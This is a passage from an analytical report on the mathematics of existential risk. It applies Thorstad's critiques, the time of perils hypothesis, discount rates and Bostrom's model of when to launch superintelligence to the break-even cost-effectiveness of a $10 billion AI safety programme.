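Thorstad considers ways the stakes could be astronomical even if the risk stays high. One is for centuries to grow in value, since later ones might have more people living longer and better lives. The nth century might be worth n times as much as this one (linear growth), n² times (quadratic) or n³ times (cubic). Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv/r, fv(2 − r)/r² or fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³, respectively. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, as a multiple of the present century's value.

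| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth helps much less when the risk is high, because humanity is unlikely to survive long enough to benefit. With cubic growth, the fiftieth century is worth 125,000 times as much as the first, but at a 20% risk per century, humanity has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving to the end of it. The $10 billion programme would have a break-even probability of about 1 in 30 million, still more than 300 times the threshold in Bostrom's case.

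Exponential growth can have a much larger effect. At a 20% risk of extinction per century, the expected value of the future is infinite if each century is at least 25% more valuable than the last. Thorstad considers it implausible that such growth could continue forever. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. Wealth also doesn't translate directly into welfare, since someone a million times richer than another person is not a million times better off.

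The future might also contain fewer people than the model assumes. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites a projection by Geruso and Spears in which women eventually have 1.66 children each on average. The population then shrinks so much that at most 30 billion more people are ever born. If each lives a hundred years, that is 3 × 10¹² life-years in total. The programme then breaks even at about 0.003 pp, even if nothing ever drives humanity extinct.

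But value could also jump suddenly. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that a civilisation lasting only 10,000 years could be enormously valuable if it created vast numbers of happy digital minds. Suppose every century after the tenth is a million times as valuable as each of the first ten. At a constant 20% risk per century, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving the first ten, and the programme's break-even probability falls to about one in five billion. Unlike gradual growth of the kind in the table, a large, early jump can therefore make the stakes astronomical even if the risk stays at 20%.

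### If the programme lowers the risk for longer

A treaty or safety technique might work for more than one century. In the Simple Model, removing all risk for the next N centuries adds N centuries of value, so even a perfect safeguard that lasts a thousand years adds only ten centuries of value.

If a measure removes a share f of the risk in every future century, it is worth

(f / (1 − f)) × v/r.

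If the extinction risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in this century alone is worth a tenth of a century, while cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of a century. Cutting it by 90% in every century is worth 45 centuries. The remaining 2% risk per century would still be likely to end humanity within about a hundred centuries.

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for Rethink Priorities, rebuilds the model with years as the unit of time, so that it can include effects shorter than a century. In one calculation, risk and value are both constant, and an intervention removes a ten-thousandth of the risk. If the effect lasts 5 years, it is worth 0.0005 years of a world like today's. If it lasts 50 years, it is worth about ten times as much. But extending it from 500 to 2,000 years raises its value by less than half, because humanity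 probably won't survive to benefit from the later part.

Muñoz Morán suspects that few measures that greatly reduce the risk would last more than 50 years. For example, a new government may repeal a law restricting AI computing power. And if somebody else would have taken the same measure a few years later, the programme's effect lasts only those few years.

### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis holds that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. In Thorstad's version, the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level, q. Removing a share f of this century's risk is worth

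fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q)/q.

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is at most fv. The second part is the chance that the cut prevents extinction this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future.

For example, suppose a programme removes a tenth of a 20% risk, the danger lasts two centuries, and the risk then falls to 0.1%. The second part is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or about 16 centuries. The first part adds only 0.04 centuries. Thorstad's results for other assumptions, also in centuries, are as follows.

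| Risk after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

For surviving this century to be very valuable, the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. If both can expect a long and happy life afterwards, the first should spend a lot on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

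For the $10 billion programme, the break-even probability is about 1 in 8 million if two dangerous centuries are followed by a 0.1% risk. If the danger lasts twenty centuries instead, the break-even probability is about 1 in 190,000.

Reducing today's extinction risk can still be valuable if the safe period that follows starts late or is interrupted. Muñoz Morán adds a second dangerous period after the first safe one, as might happen if humanity later met hostile aliens. In most of the report's cases, this lowers the value of a cut in today's risk by less than a fifth. The effect would be larger if the second period were longer or more dangerous.

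Growth in the world's value also matters much more if extinction risk eventually falls and stays low. Under Muñoz Morán's assumptions about the time of perils, removing a ten-thousandth of the risk for five years is worth about 0.009 years of today's world if value stays constant. If value grows cubically, it is worth about 55,000 years, or about six million times as much.

### Why the risk might fall

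People who think the risk is high usually argue that humanity has acquired powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk could rise. Thorstad examines three reasons why it might fall instead and finds none convincing.

The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped humanity would become wise enough to manage its powers, and Ord expects it to acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks neither explains how these changes would reduce extinction risk by a factor of thousands. A country with more than 5% of the world's population already has some reason to prevent extinction for its own citizens' sake, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people whose interests it considers by at most twenty.

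Another argument, from economics, is that people should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. In a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, this spending can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger. Risks from AI and engineered pandemics come mainly from technology, and research meant to improve safety can create new dangers. For example, a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also be used to direct them at it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, whereas each country has an incentive to leave the cost to others.

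Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which make up very little of the risk in Ord's estimates. It would offer less protection against a hostile AI system or an engineered disease that could spread between planets. Colonies many light-years apart might have years of warning, but humanity would need millennia to settle them.

### Whether aligned AI could make humanity safe

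Thorstad sets aside a fourth possibility, that AI itself ends the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper. That possibility is the most relevant to this report, since AI safety programmes partly aim to bring it about.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, distinguishes dangers that recur every year from those that humanity faces once. Nuclear war could happen in any year that countries have nuclear weapons. Superintelligent AI may instead involve a single transition, after which much of the danger is over. Such AI may also be impossible to build, in which case it was never a danger.

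Other extinction risks would remain after the AI transition. Suppose the total risk is 20% a century, and AI accounts for half of it but poses no risk after this century. The remaining risk is then 10% a century, so surviving this century is worth ten centuries, instead of five if the risk stayed at 20%. The programme's break-even probability falls only to 1 in 100,000.

For the stakes to be astronomical, AI also has to suppress other extinction risks. It might detect new diseases before they spread, enforce bans on dangerous weapons, or help people settle other planets quickly. The critique suggests that a benign AI system might do this if it gained a permanent advantage over all its rivals. The critique gives a subjective probability of 5% to 10% that AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival.

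*The Economics of p(doom)* leaves open whether advanced AI would raise or lower the background risk, meaning the risk from all the causes that an AI safety programme doesn't affect. People who think AI could overpower humanity have some reason to take seriously the possibility that it would lower this risk, because a system capable of defeating every government could probably also protect people from most other threats, if it had the right goals. But several competing systems, each serving a different state, might make new weapons faster than they made defences. A single dominant system would have to keep both its goals and its advantage for millions of years to keep the risk low, and its control could itself amount to disempowerment.

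A reader of *Contra Thorstad* also points out that relying on AI for lasting safety adds an assumption to the longtermist argument. Besides a dangerous technology and a large future, the argument now requires a technology that can reduce every other risk almost to zero. People who don't expect superintelligence have little reason to believe in such a technology.

### Cumulative risk and the biosecurity estimates

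Bostrom's conservative case illustrates what Thorstad calls the mistake of focusing on cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at some point over a long period. Cutting that risk by 10⁻⁸ is much harder than it sounds, because for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk per century has to be below about two in a million. Ord's estimate for this century is almost 100,000 times higher.

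The present generation also can't do much about most of the cumulative risk, because it depends on what people do in the distant future. If this generation runs a one-in-ten risk of extinction, bringing the average down to one in a million per century would require no risk at all for the next hundred thousand centuries. We have no way to make our descendants avoid all risk for that long.

Thorstad applies his second correction, for background risk, to a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of how much good biosecurity spending does. They suppose that spending $250 billion removes 1% of the risk of biological extinction, and that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ life-years (10 billion people for a million years). On these assumptions, the cost per life-year saved is low even if the biological risk is tiny.

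If other dangers are likely to end humanity much sooner, fewer life-years are at stake. Let b be the biological risk per century and r the total risk. Removing 1% of the biological risk this century then adds

0.01b × 10¹²/r

life-years. At b = 2% and r = 20%, that is a billion life-years, at $250 each. The cost was about $0.13 in the original estimate. The table gives this and two other cases, from the wide range of biological risks that Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered.

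| Biological risk per century | Original cost per life-year | Total risk of 20%, cut in every century | Total risk of 20%, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 0.00016% | $1,600 | $625,000 | $3.1 million |

Global health charities provide life-years for about $100 each, so biosecurity looks like a poor choice on most of the corrected figures. It compares better if the total extinction risk is lower. At a total risk of 1% per century, reducing the risk in this century alone costs about $1,800 per life-year in the middle row.

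The correction affects AI spending less because AI makes up a much larger share of the total risk. If AI accounts for 10 percentage points of a 20% risk, spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the AI risk would buy life-years at $50 each. At Lewis's pessimistic estimate of $100 billion for the same cut, they would cost $20 each, less than they cost through GiveWell's charities. So counting a few extra centuries can be enough to make AI safety a better choice than mosquito nets for some donors, if they ignore any effects the nets have on later generations.

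### A small chance of lasting safety

All these results assume a known level of future risk. Averaging over several possible levels, as Tarsney does, can make the stakes much higher. *Extinction risk and longtermism* compares two estimates of the yearly risk. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used 0.1% a year to discount the future, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the figure should be at least ten times lower. At 0.1%, humanity lasts 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01% it lasts 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which is what a known risk of 0.018% a year would give. The lower estimate counts for more because it accounts for most of those expected years.

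Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, makes the same objection to Thorstad's conclusion. Thorstad calls the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis inconclusive, but Chappell replies that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. A 1% chance of an astronomically valuable future is enough to make the expected stakes very high, unless it is cancelled out by an equally likely future that is as bad as the first is good.

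This can be worked out for the $10 billion programme. Suppose that, if humanity survives this century, there are just two possibilities. Either the risk stays at 20% a century for ever, and surviving is worth 5 centuries, or it falls to one in a million, and surviving is worth a million centuries. At a 1% chance of lasting safety, the expected stakes are

0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 5 ≈ 10,005 centuries,

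or about 10¹⁶ life-years. The programme breaks even at one in 100 million.

| Chance of lasting safety | Expected stakes | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 centuries | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in a million | 6 centuries | 1 in 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 105 centuries | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 10,005 centuries | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 100,000 centuries | 1 in a billion |
| 100% | 1 million centuries | 1 in 10 billion |

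If the chance of lasting safety is 1%, the safe scenario provides more than 99.9% of the expected value. The two scenarios contribute equally when that chance is about 1 in 200,000. Someone who thinks later risks make the long-term future unimportant has to believe the chance is lower than that, or reject expected value as a guide.

The figure in the left-hand column has to be the chance of lasting safety in the worlds where the programme prevents a catastrophe. That chance may be lower than average, since a society that only just avoided disaster might not manage AI well afterwards. The programme might also only delay a catastrophe by a few years. *Contra Thorstad* allows for some of this by supposing a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity first. Together, these chances make preventing extinction worth a hundredth of what it would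 be if safety were guaranteed. Bentham's Bulldog considers that a small loss, because he starts from an estimate of 10⁵² future people.

### Whether 1% is too high

Thorstad answered on his blog in December 2025. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) objects that Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog assign such probabilities without giving new evidence for them. The version of the hypothesis that produces very high stakes combines several claims:

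- The risk is very high now.
- It will fall within a few centuries.
- It will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for a million years or more.

Thorstad sees no reason to assume that all of these together have a probability near 1%. As a parody, he imagines a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas songs for ever, and he would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless incompatible stories about the distant future, so most must be extremely improbable, and we would need evidence to give any one of them a higher probability.

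He also objects to repeating this move. In the worked example, a 1% chance of lasting safety reduces the expected stakes in the safe scenario from a million centuries to 10,000. If an astronomical future also depends on two other assumptions, each with an independent 1% chance, the expected stakes drop to one century, less than the five centuries at stake if the danger never falls. Starting from 10⁵² people instead of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ leaves room for many more such reductions, but the larger estimate also needs more assumptions.

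In a comment on the post, Chappell replied that Thorstad can't treat his own starting probabilities as the default. Chappell finds it reasonably plausible that the risk will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries, and thinks Thorstad is far too confident that AI won't radically improve safety. The comparison with carols is also weak in one respect, because most people want humanity to survive and many would work to achieve lasting safety, while almost nobody wants endless carols.

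The first of Thorstad's four claims is unnecessary for the $10 billion programme, because the break-even reduction doesn't depend on today's risk. The hardest claim to support is that the risk stays low without exception. A civilisation that is safe for 10,000 years and then faces a 20% risk every century would last about 100 centuries on average, not a million.

The risk could also decline gradually, for example in inverse proportion to the number of centuries humanity has already survived. The expected length of the future would then be infinite, without anyone having to claim that a particular century is almost perfectly safe. After noticing this possibility, one reader of Chappell's post withdrew the objection that believing in lasting safety requires implausible confidence that humanity will survive any particular later century.

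That result is less powerful than it sounds, because the total grows extremely slowly. Suppose the risk is one in five this century, one in six the next, one in seven the century after, and so on. If all centuries are equally valuable, surviving this one is worth only about 73 centuries over the billion years for which Earth may remain habitable. The programme then breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 730,000. If value instead grows linearly with time, surviving is worth about 50 million centuries, and the break-even probability falls to 1 in 500 billion.

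## Giving future people partial weight or counting a limited number of years

The $10 billion programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.03 percentage points when people not yet born count for nothing, or by one in ten billion when everyone in Bostrom's conservative case counts in full. Many people would reject both positions. They care what happens to their grandchildren and would be sorry to learn that humanity will die out in 500 years, but they don't think a stranger living a million years from now has the same claim on them as a neighbour.

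There are three simple options between ignoring future generations and counting them fully. A fixed weight counts every future person as the same fraction of a present person, such as 1%. A yearly discount rate reduces the weight over time, so at 1% a year someone alive a century from now counts about 37% as much as someone alive today. A cut-off date counts everyone in full up to a certain year and nobody after it.

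### The $10 billion programme under each method

Suppose 10 billion people are alive in each future year. A cut-off after 100 years then adds 10¹⁰ × 100 = 10¹² life-years to the 3.3 × 10¹¹ that present people have left. The donor could still buy 10⁸ life-years from health charities, so the break-even reduction is

10⁸ / (1.33 × 10¹²) = 0.000075, or about 0.008 pp.

A discount rate of 1% a year adds the same amount, because the weights of all future years sum to 1/0.01, or 100. Even if humanity lasts for ever, its future counts as 100 full years.

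Giving future people a fixed weight sets no such ceiling. A constant population of 10 billion would live Bostrom's 10¹⁸ life-years in 100 million years. At a weight of one per cent, those would count as 10¹⁶ life-years, still 30,000 times the number that people alive today have left.

| How future people count | Life-years added | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0.03 pp |
| In full for 100 years | 10¹² | 0.008 pp |
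| In full for 1,000 years | 10¹³ | 0.001 pp |
| Discounted at 1% a year | 10¹² | 0.008 pp |
| Discounted at 0.1% a year | 10¹³ | 0.001 pp |
| Fixed weight of one in a million | 10¹² | 0.008 pp |
| Fixed weight of 1% | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100 million |
| In full, without limit | 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10 billion |

The cut-off and discounting rows count some years twice, because people alive today will make up much of the population for the next few decades. Removing this overlap raises the 0.008 pp figure to 0.01 pp.

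An astronomical total remains very large even when future people get a small fixed weight. The weight has to be as low as one in a million before it adds no more than a 100-year cut-off does. Discounting and cut-offs limit how many years count, so it hardly matters whether humanity lasts ten thousand years or a billion. A 1% weight has a modest effect only if the future is short. If every later century carries a 20% risk of extinction, as in one version of Thorstad's Simple Model, a 1% weight adds only 50 billion life-years, and the break-even is 0.026 percentage points.

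Moral uncertainty can have the same effect as a fixed weight. Someone might be 99% sure that a 1% discount rate is right but think there is a 1% chance that future people count in full. If they average the two views by probability, the second contributes 10¹⁶ life-years and the break-even probability falls to one in 100 million. They could avoid that result only by putting the chance of full weight at around one in a million or lower, or by refusing to average moral views this way.

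The three methods also give very different results for the bomb with a thousand-year timer. If it would kill 10 billion people, a 100-year cut-off counts none of the deaths. A 1% discount rate counts them as about 430,000 deaths today, and a 1% fixed weight as 100 million. The cut-off is the hardest to defend as a moral principle, since it gives someone alive in year 100 full weight and someone alive in year 101 none. The better argument for it is that nobody can predict what a programme will achieve so far ahead.

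### The dispute over pure time preference

Economists discount future benefits for several reasons, and only one of them is that later welfare matters less. The standard formula, the Ramsey rule, is

r = δ + μg.

Here r is the discount rate, δ is the rate of pure time preference (the discount on welfare itself), μ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The growth term is a reason to discount money but not years of life, so for the programme the dispute is mainly about δ.

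In 1928, Frank Ramsey, the mathematician behind the rule, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible." Parfit agreed that time in itself makes no moral difference. He argued that if someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a hundred years later, the injury is just as bad as if it had happened right away.

The argument became prominent in climate economics. The Stern Review set δ at 0.1% a year, purely to allow for the chance that humanity would die out. The economist William Nordhaus objected that the discount rate should be consistent with the returns people demand when they save and invest, and he used 1.5% for δ. For the $10 billion programme, the break-even is 0.001 pp at the Stern Review's rate and about 0.01 pp at Nordhaus's. This tenfold difference matters a great deal for climate policy, but it is small compared with the factor of three million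 between counting nobody in the future and counting everyone.

Stern's 0.1% is a forecast of the yearly risk of extinction and doesn't imply that future people matter less. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that this rate gives humanity a 99.3% chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. The paper argues that this is much too pessimistic, partly because AI may be a one-time danger. Including the 0.1% in an estimate that already allows for later extinction risks would also count those risks twice.

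Nordhaus's approach depends on which behaviour economists look at. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis in which people in experiments discounted the future by an average of 33% a year, while models of whole economies typically use around 5%. At 33%, everyone born in the future adds 30 billion life-years, less than a tenth of the life-years present people have left.

People's impatience about their own lives is also weak evidence about how to treat others. A 2019 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible*, defends impatience within a life by arguing that it is good to satisfy people's preferences, even arbitrary ones, such as a New York Knicks fan's wish for the team to win sooner. But the argument doesn't extend across generations, because the people who are impatient are not the people who would have to wait.

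The growth term has its own problems. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, is sceptical of both the ethical and the economic arguments for discounting over horizons as long as those of climate policy. The economic argument uses time as a stand-in for rising wealth, which is especially doubtful for AI because the survivors of a catastrophe would probably be poorer than people today.

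### Special concern for children and grandchildren

A more promising defence of discounting appeals to relationships. Most people think parents may, and perhaps should, care more about their own children than about strangers. A generation might likewise owe more to its children and grandchildren than to people thousands of years away. Mogensen (2022) calls this discounting for kinship in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*. In a talk, Mogensen suggests that the economist Kenneth Arrow may have been the first to propose it. Stern later described it as the "only ethical argument for positive δ that has some traction".

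If concern halves with each 30-year generation (a discount rate of about 2.3% a year), future people add roughly 430 billion life-years. The programme then breaks even if it reduces risk by 0.013 pp, a little less than half the reduction required when future people are not counted.

Parfit gave two replies in *Reasons and Persons*. The first is that people owe something even to those with no connection to them, so the weight given to remote descendants should level off above zero. If the weight halves every generation but never drops below 1%, the far future again contributes about 10¹⁶ life-years, and the break-even probability returns to one in 100 million. Kinship justifies caring more about near generations, but it limits the total only if the remotest people count for almost nothing.

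Parfit also replies that special relationships don't excuse serious harm. A government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but it may not move a dangerous weapons test abroad and discount the deaths there. A donor deciding whether to fund safety research could therefore appeal to kinship more easily than a company deciding whether to release a dangerous system.

Kinship also doesn't correspond exactly to distance in time, since a person's grandchildren, who may not be born for decades, are closer kin than most people alive today. Mogensen answers Parfit's objections but finds several limitations in the view. He argues that these mostly disappear when a decision concerns the global community as a whole, as climate policy does. Decisions about preventing an AI catastrophe also concern the whole global community.

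### How governments treat distant benefits

Governments combine discounting with a limit on the number of years they count. The clearest example is *The Green Book* (2013), HM Treasury's appraisal manual for the British government, last updated in October 2026. Before that update, the discount rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% afterwards. Since 2018, HM Treasury has also limited the calculations to 125 years.

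The old 3.5% discount rate consisted of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth, and 1% for catastrophic and other risks. Health benefits had a separate rate of 1.5%, because growing richer doesn't make a year of life less valuable. If that rate applied for all 125 years, future people would add about 560 billion life-years, and the $10 billion programme would break even if it reduced the risk by 0.011 percentage points, for a donor who can still buy life-years at $100 each.

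Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended lowering the discount rate to 3%, falling to 2.5% after year 30 and 2.25% after year 75. The government has adopted the 3% headline rate. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

The discount rates fall with time because future economic growth is uncertain. If growth is slow, later generations will be poorer than expected and an extra benefit will be worth more to them. Slow-growth scenarios, which have low discount rates, therefore make up a growing share of the average as the horizon lengthens. Freeman and Groom's own estimates suggest a fall of 0.75 percentage points over a century and little change after that.

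They would keep pure time preference at 0.5% but drop the separate rate for health. Departments would convert health benefits into money, perhaps assuming that the value of health rises by about 2% a year, and then discount as usual. A life-year would in effect lose only about 1% of its weight each year at first, and less later on. The next 125 years would count as about 84 full years, and the programme would break even at 0.009 percentage points.

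Freeman and Groom also propose a starting discount rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which protect society against severe systemic risks, such as pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. AI safety could plausibly qualify. Because the value of health would then grow faster than the discount rate, later life-years would count for more than earlier ones. The 125-year total would rise to about 2.2 trillion life-years, and the break-even would fall to 0.004 pp.

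For effects more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom recommend that analysts examine the consequences for welfare explicitly instead of using a standard discount rate, because tiny differences in the rate change the results enormously over such periods. They give the same advice for very large projects that could change the growth of the whole economy. Preventing human extinction would belong in both categories, so the schedule does not set an official value for the distant future.

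American practice gives later people less weight. At the 7% discount rate for federal programmes, all future people would add about 140 billion life-years, making the break-even risk reduction 0.02 percentage points. The rules for regulations also let analysts test a lower but still positive rate when a measure has important effects on later generations.

### One future generation in Jones's model

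Jones takes a simpler approach and adds one future generation as large as the present one. He values a newborn's life at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40. This triples the value of surviving and, at a 1% risk, raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year.

Spending less than triples because each further dollar removes less risk and is harder to give up. Tripling the value in Jones's equation gives about 27%. The published 29.5% fits multiplying that value by about 3.7, apparently because Jones subtracts the ten years before the danger arrives from present lives but not from future ones.

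Adding a generation lowers the minimum risk at which any spending is worthwhile from 0.24% to 0.08%, or from 2.4% to about 0.8% when all ten years of spending are counted. Jones's baseline risk of 1% is below 2.4% but above 0.8%, so the best amount to spend rises from nothing to between 2.7% and 4.9% of GDP a year, depending on which multiple is right.

In Jones's simulations, the average best share rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the best amount is zero in 15.0% of runs, down from 33.1%. These results use his original treatment of time, so the levels are too high.

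Jones calls this altruism "quite limited", and it is tiny compared with a fixed weight of 1%. Bostrom's conservative case contains 10¹⁶ future lives, over a million times the present population, so counting one generation amounts to a weight of about one in a million. A 1% weight would add the equivalent of about 12,000 generations. In Jones's equation, optimal spending would then be about 92% of GDP for ten years, or 83% with all ten years counted, which few people who think they give the future a small weight would accept.

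### How extinction risk can make people less willing to prevent it

A discount rate can also rise because people expect extinction. Growiec and Prettner show in *The Paradox of Doom* that the higher rate could weaken the incentive to prevent extinction.

In their model, each person has a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes, and humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct. Someone who cares only about their own consumption discounts the future at about m + M a year, and so treats the two risks as interchangeable.

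This changes for people who care about their descendants as much as themselves. If births replace deaths, they can expect somebody to enjoy whatever they save, even if they die first. Their own mortality therefore doesn't affect their discount rate, which is just M. Extinction still matters because it kills their descendants too. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" case, in which children count for less because each carries only half of a parent's genes, so ordinary mortality matters somewhat.

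The table gives the discount rates for an ordinary risk of death of 2% a year. The middle row shows the case where births offset half the effect of mortality.

| Whom the person cares about | Extinction risk of 0.1% a year | Extinction risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only themselves | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Their genetic line | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| All their descendants equally | 0.1% | 1.0% |

As extinction risk rises, the people who care most about later generations become impatient fastest. For them, the tenfold rise cuts the value of the future from 1,000 years of present welfare to 100. A measure that lowers this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth a tenth of a year instead of a full year. Growiec and Prettner think this, along with the tendency to dismiss dangers that have never materialised, may help explain why societies invest so little in preventing catastrophes. Their result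 is theoretical, and they do not test whether people who worry about extinction plan less for the future.

The paradox depends on what the spending does. As in the Simple Model, a programme that removes a fixed share of this year's risk is worth as much when the risk is high as when it is low. Growiec and Prettner also allow an exception when people believe a measure will lower the underlying risk, because people can then support it and become more patient at the same time. They speculate that people would have to be convinced that a particular remedy works, such as a pause in dangerous AI development or a line of safety research, because warnings alone could backfire.

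The paradox also assumes that the risk continues at the same rate every year. If AI poses a single danger this decade and later risks stay the same, learning that the danger is 10% rather than 1% is a reason to save less for retirement, but it doesn't reduce the value of a programme that lowers the danger by a given number of percentage points.

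## When the cost of safety is a delay in AI's benefits

So far, the cost of safety has mostly been money. Governments and companies could also lower the risk by developing AI more slowly, which would give researchers more time to find and fix problems. Jones's spending model omits this option because it takes AI's arrival as given. But if advanced AI would cure diseases and halt ageing, people it could have saved would die during the delay.

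Whether to accept a delay can depend on whether future generations count. If everyone who might ever live counts, humanity loses very little by reaching safe superintelligence a few years late, so a tiny reduction in extinction risk justifies the wait. But a few years are a large part of the life many people alive today have left, so if only they count, the delay has to lower the risk by much more.

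### Launching now or never

In a February 2026 paper, Bostrom analyzes this trade-off for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never.

Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, and someone who faced it every year would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy when

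(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is to say x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch and m₁ the risk after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. A person with a constant yearly risk m lives another 1/m years on average, so the two options are worth q₀/m₀ and (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better when

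x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good as life today, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

Two further assumptions lower it. Many people care less about years in the distant future, and most would value ten extra years more if they had 30 left than if they had 1,390. Bostrom models the second effect with a typical estimate from health economics, which makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. The table applies his formulas to several combinations.

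| Life after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all equally valuable | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with extra years worth less | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with life twice as good and extra years worth less | 61% |
| 60 years, all equally valuable | 33% |
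| 60 years, discounted at 3% a year | 15% |

The 97% therefore depends heavily on giving full weight to years many centuries away.

### Why 97% is not an acceptable risk

Bostrom told critics of the paper that calling a 97% risk acceptable would be highly misleading. The model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises average life expectancy if the risk is below 97%.

One reason is that the model leaves out the option to wait. Launching at a 97% risk gives people 42 more years of life on average, barely more than they would have without a launch. If ten years of safety research would bring the risk down to 50%, waiting would give them more than 500 years on average, even though many would die in the meantime.

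Another objection is that an average doesn't show who lives and who dies. A footnote in the paper allows x to stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. One reader pointed out that the model would then also justify a deal that certainly kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance that everyone dies is worse than this deal, because the deal leaves survivors who can have children. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. He added that his later models account for some of what the first one ignores.

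The limit also applies only to the risk of extinction, not to every kind of AI takeover. Bostrom notes that people could tolerate an even higher risk of misaligned superintelligence, since some or all of them might survive it. But that holds only if the survivors' lives are worth living. Under coercive kinds of disempowerment, living longer could make the outcome worse.

### The break-even for one year's delay

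About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom. That is 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of 0.76% of the people alive today. A catastrophe would kill everyone, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.76 percentage points.

Two small corrections reduce this figure. The people who die during the delay lose their chance of a longer life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − P, where P is the risk at launch. Everyone else also gets an extra year of ordinary life before the launch, which is worth 1/1,400 of what success would bring. If d is the share of people who die each year, the break-even reduction is

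d × (1 − P) − 1/1,400.

Bostrom's appendix implies the same break-even formula for a year's delay, with a much higher death rate, although he doesn't state the break-even himself. He assumes people have a constant 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year, because that gives them an average of 40 more years of life.

| Risk at launch | Break-even at the real death rate (0.76%) | Break-even at Bostrom's rate (2.5%) |
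|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.68 pp | 2.40 pp |
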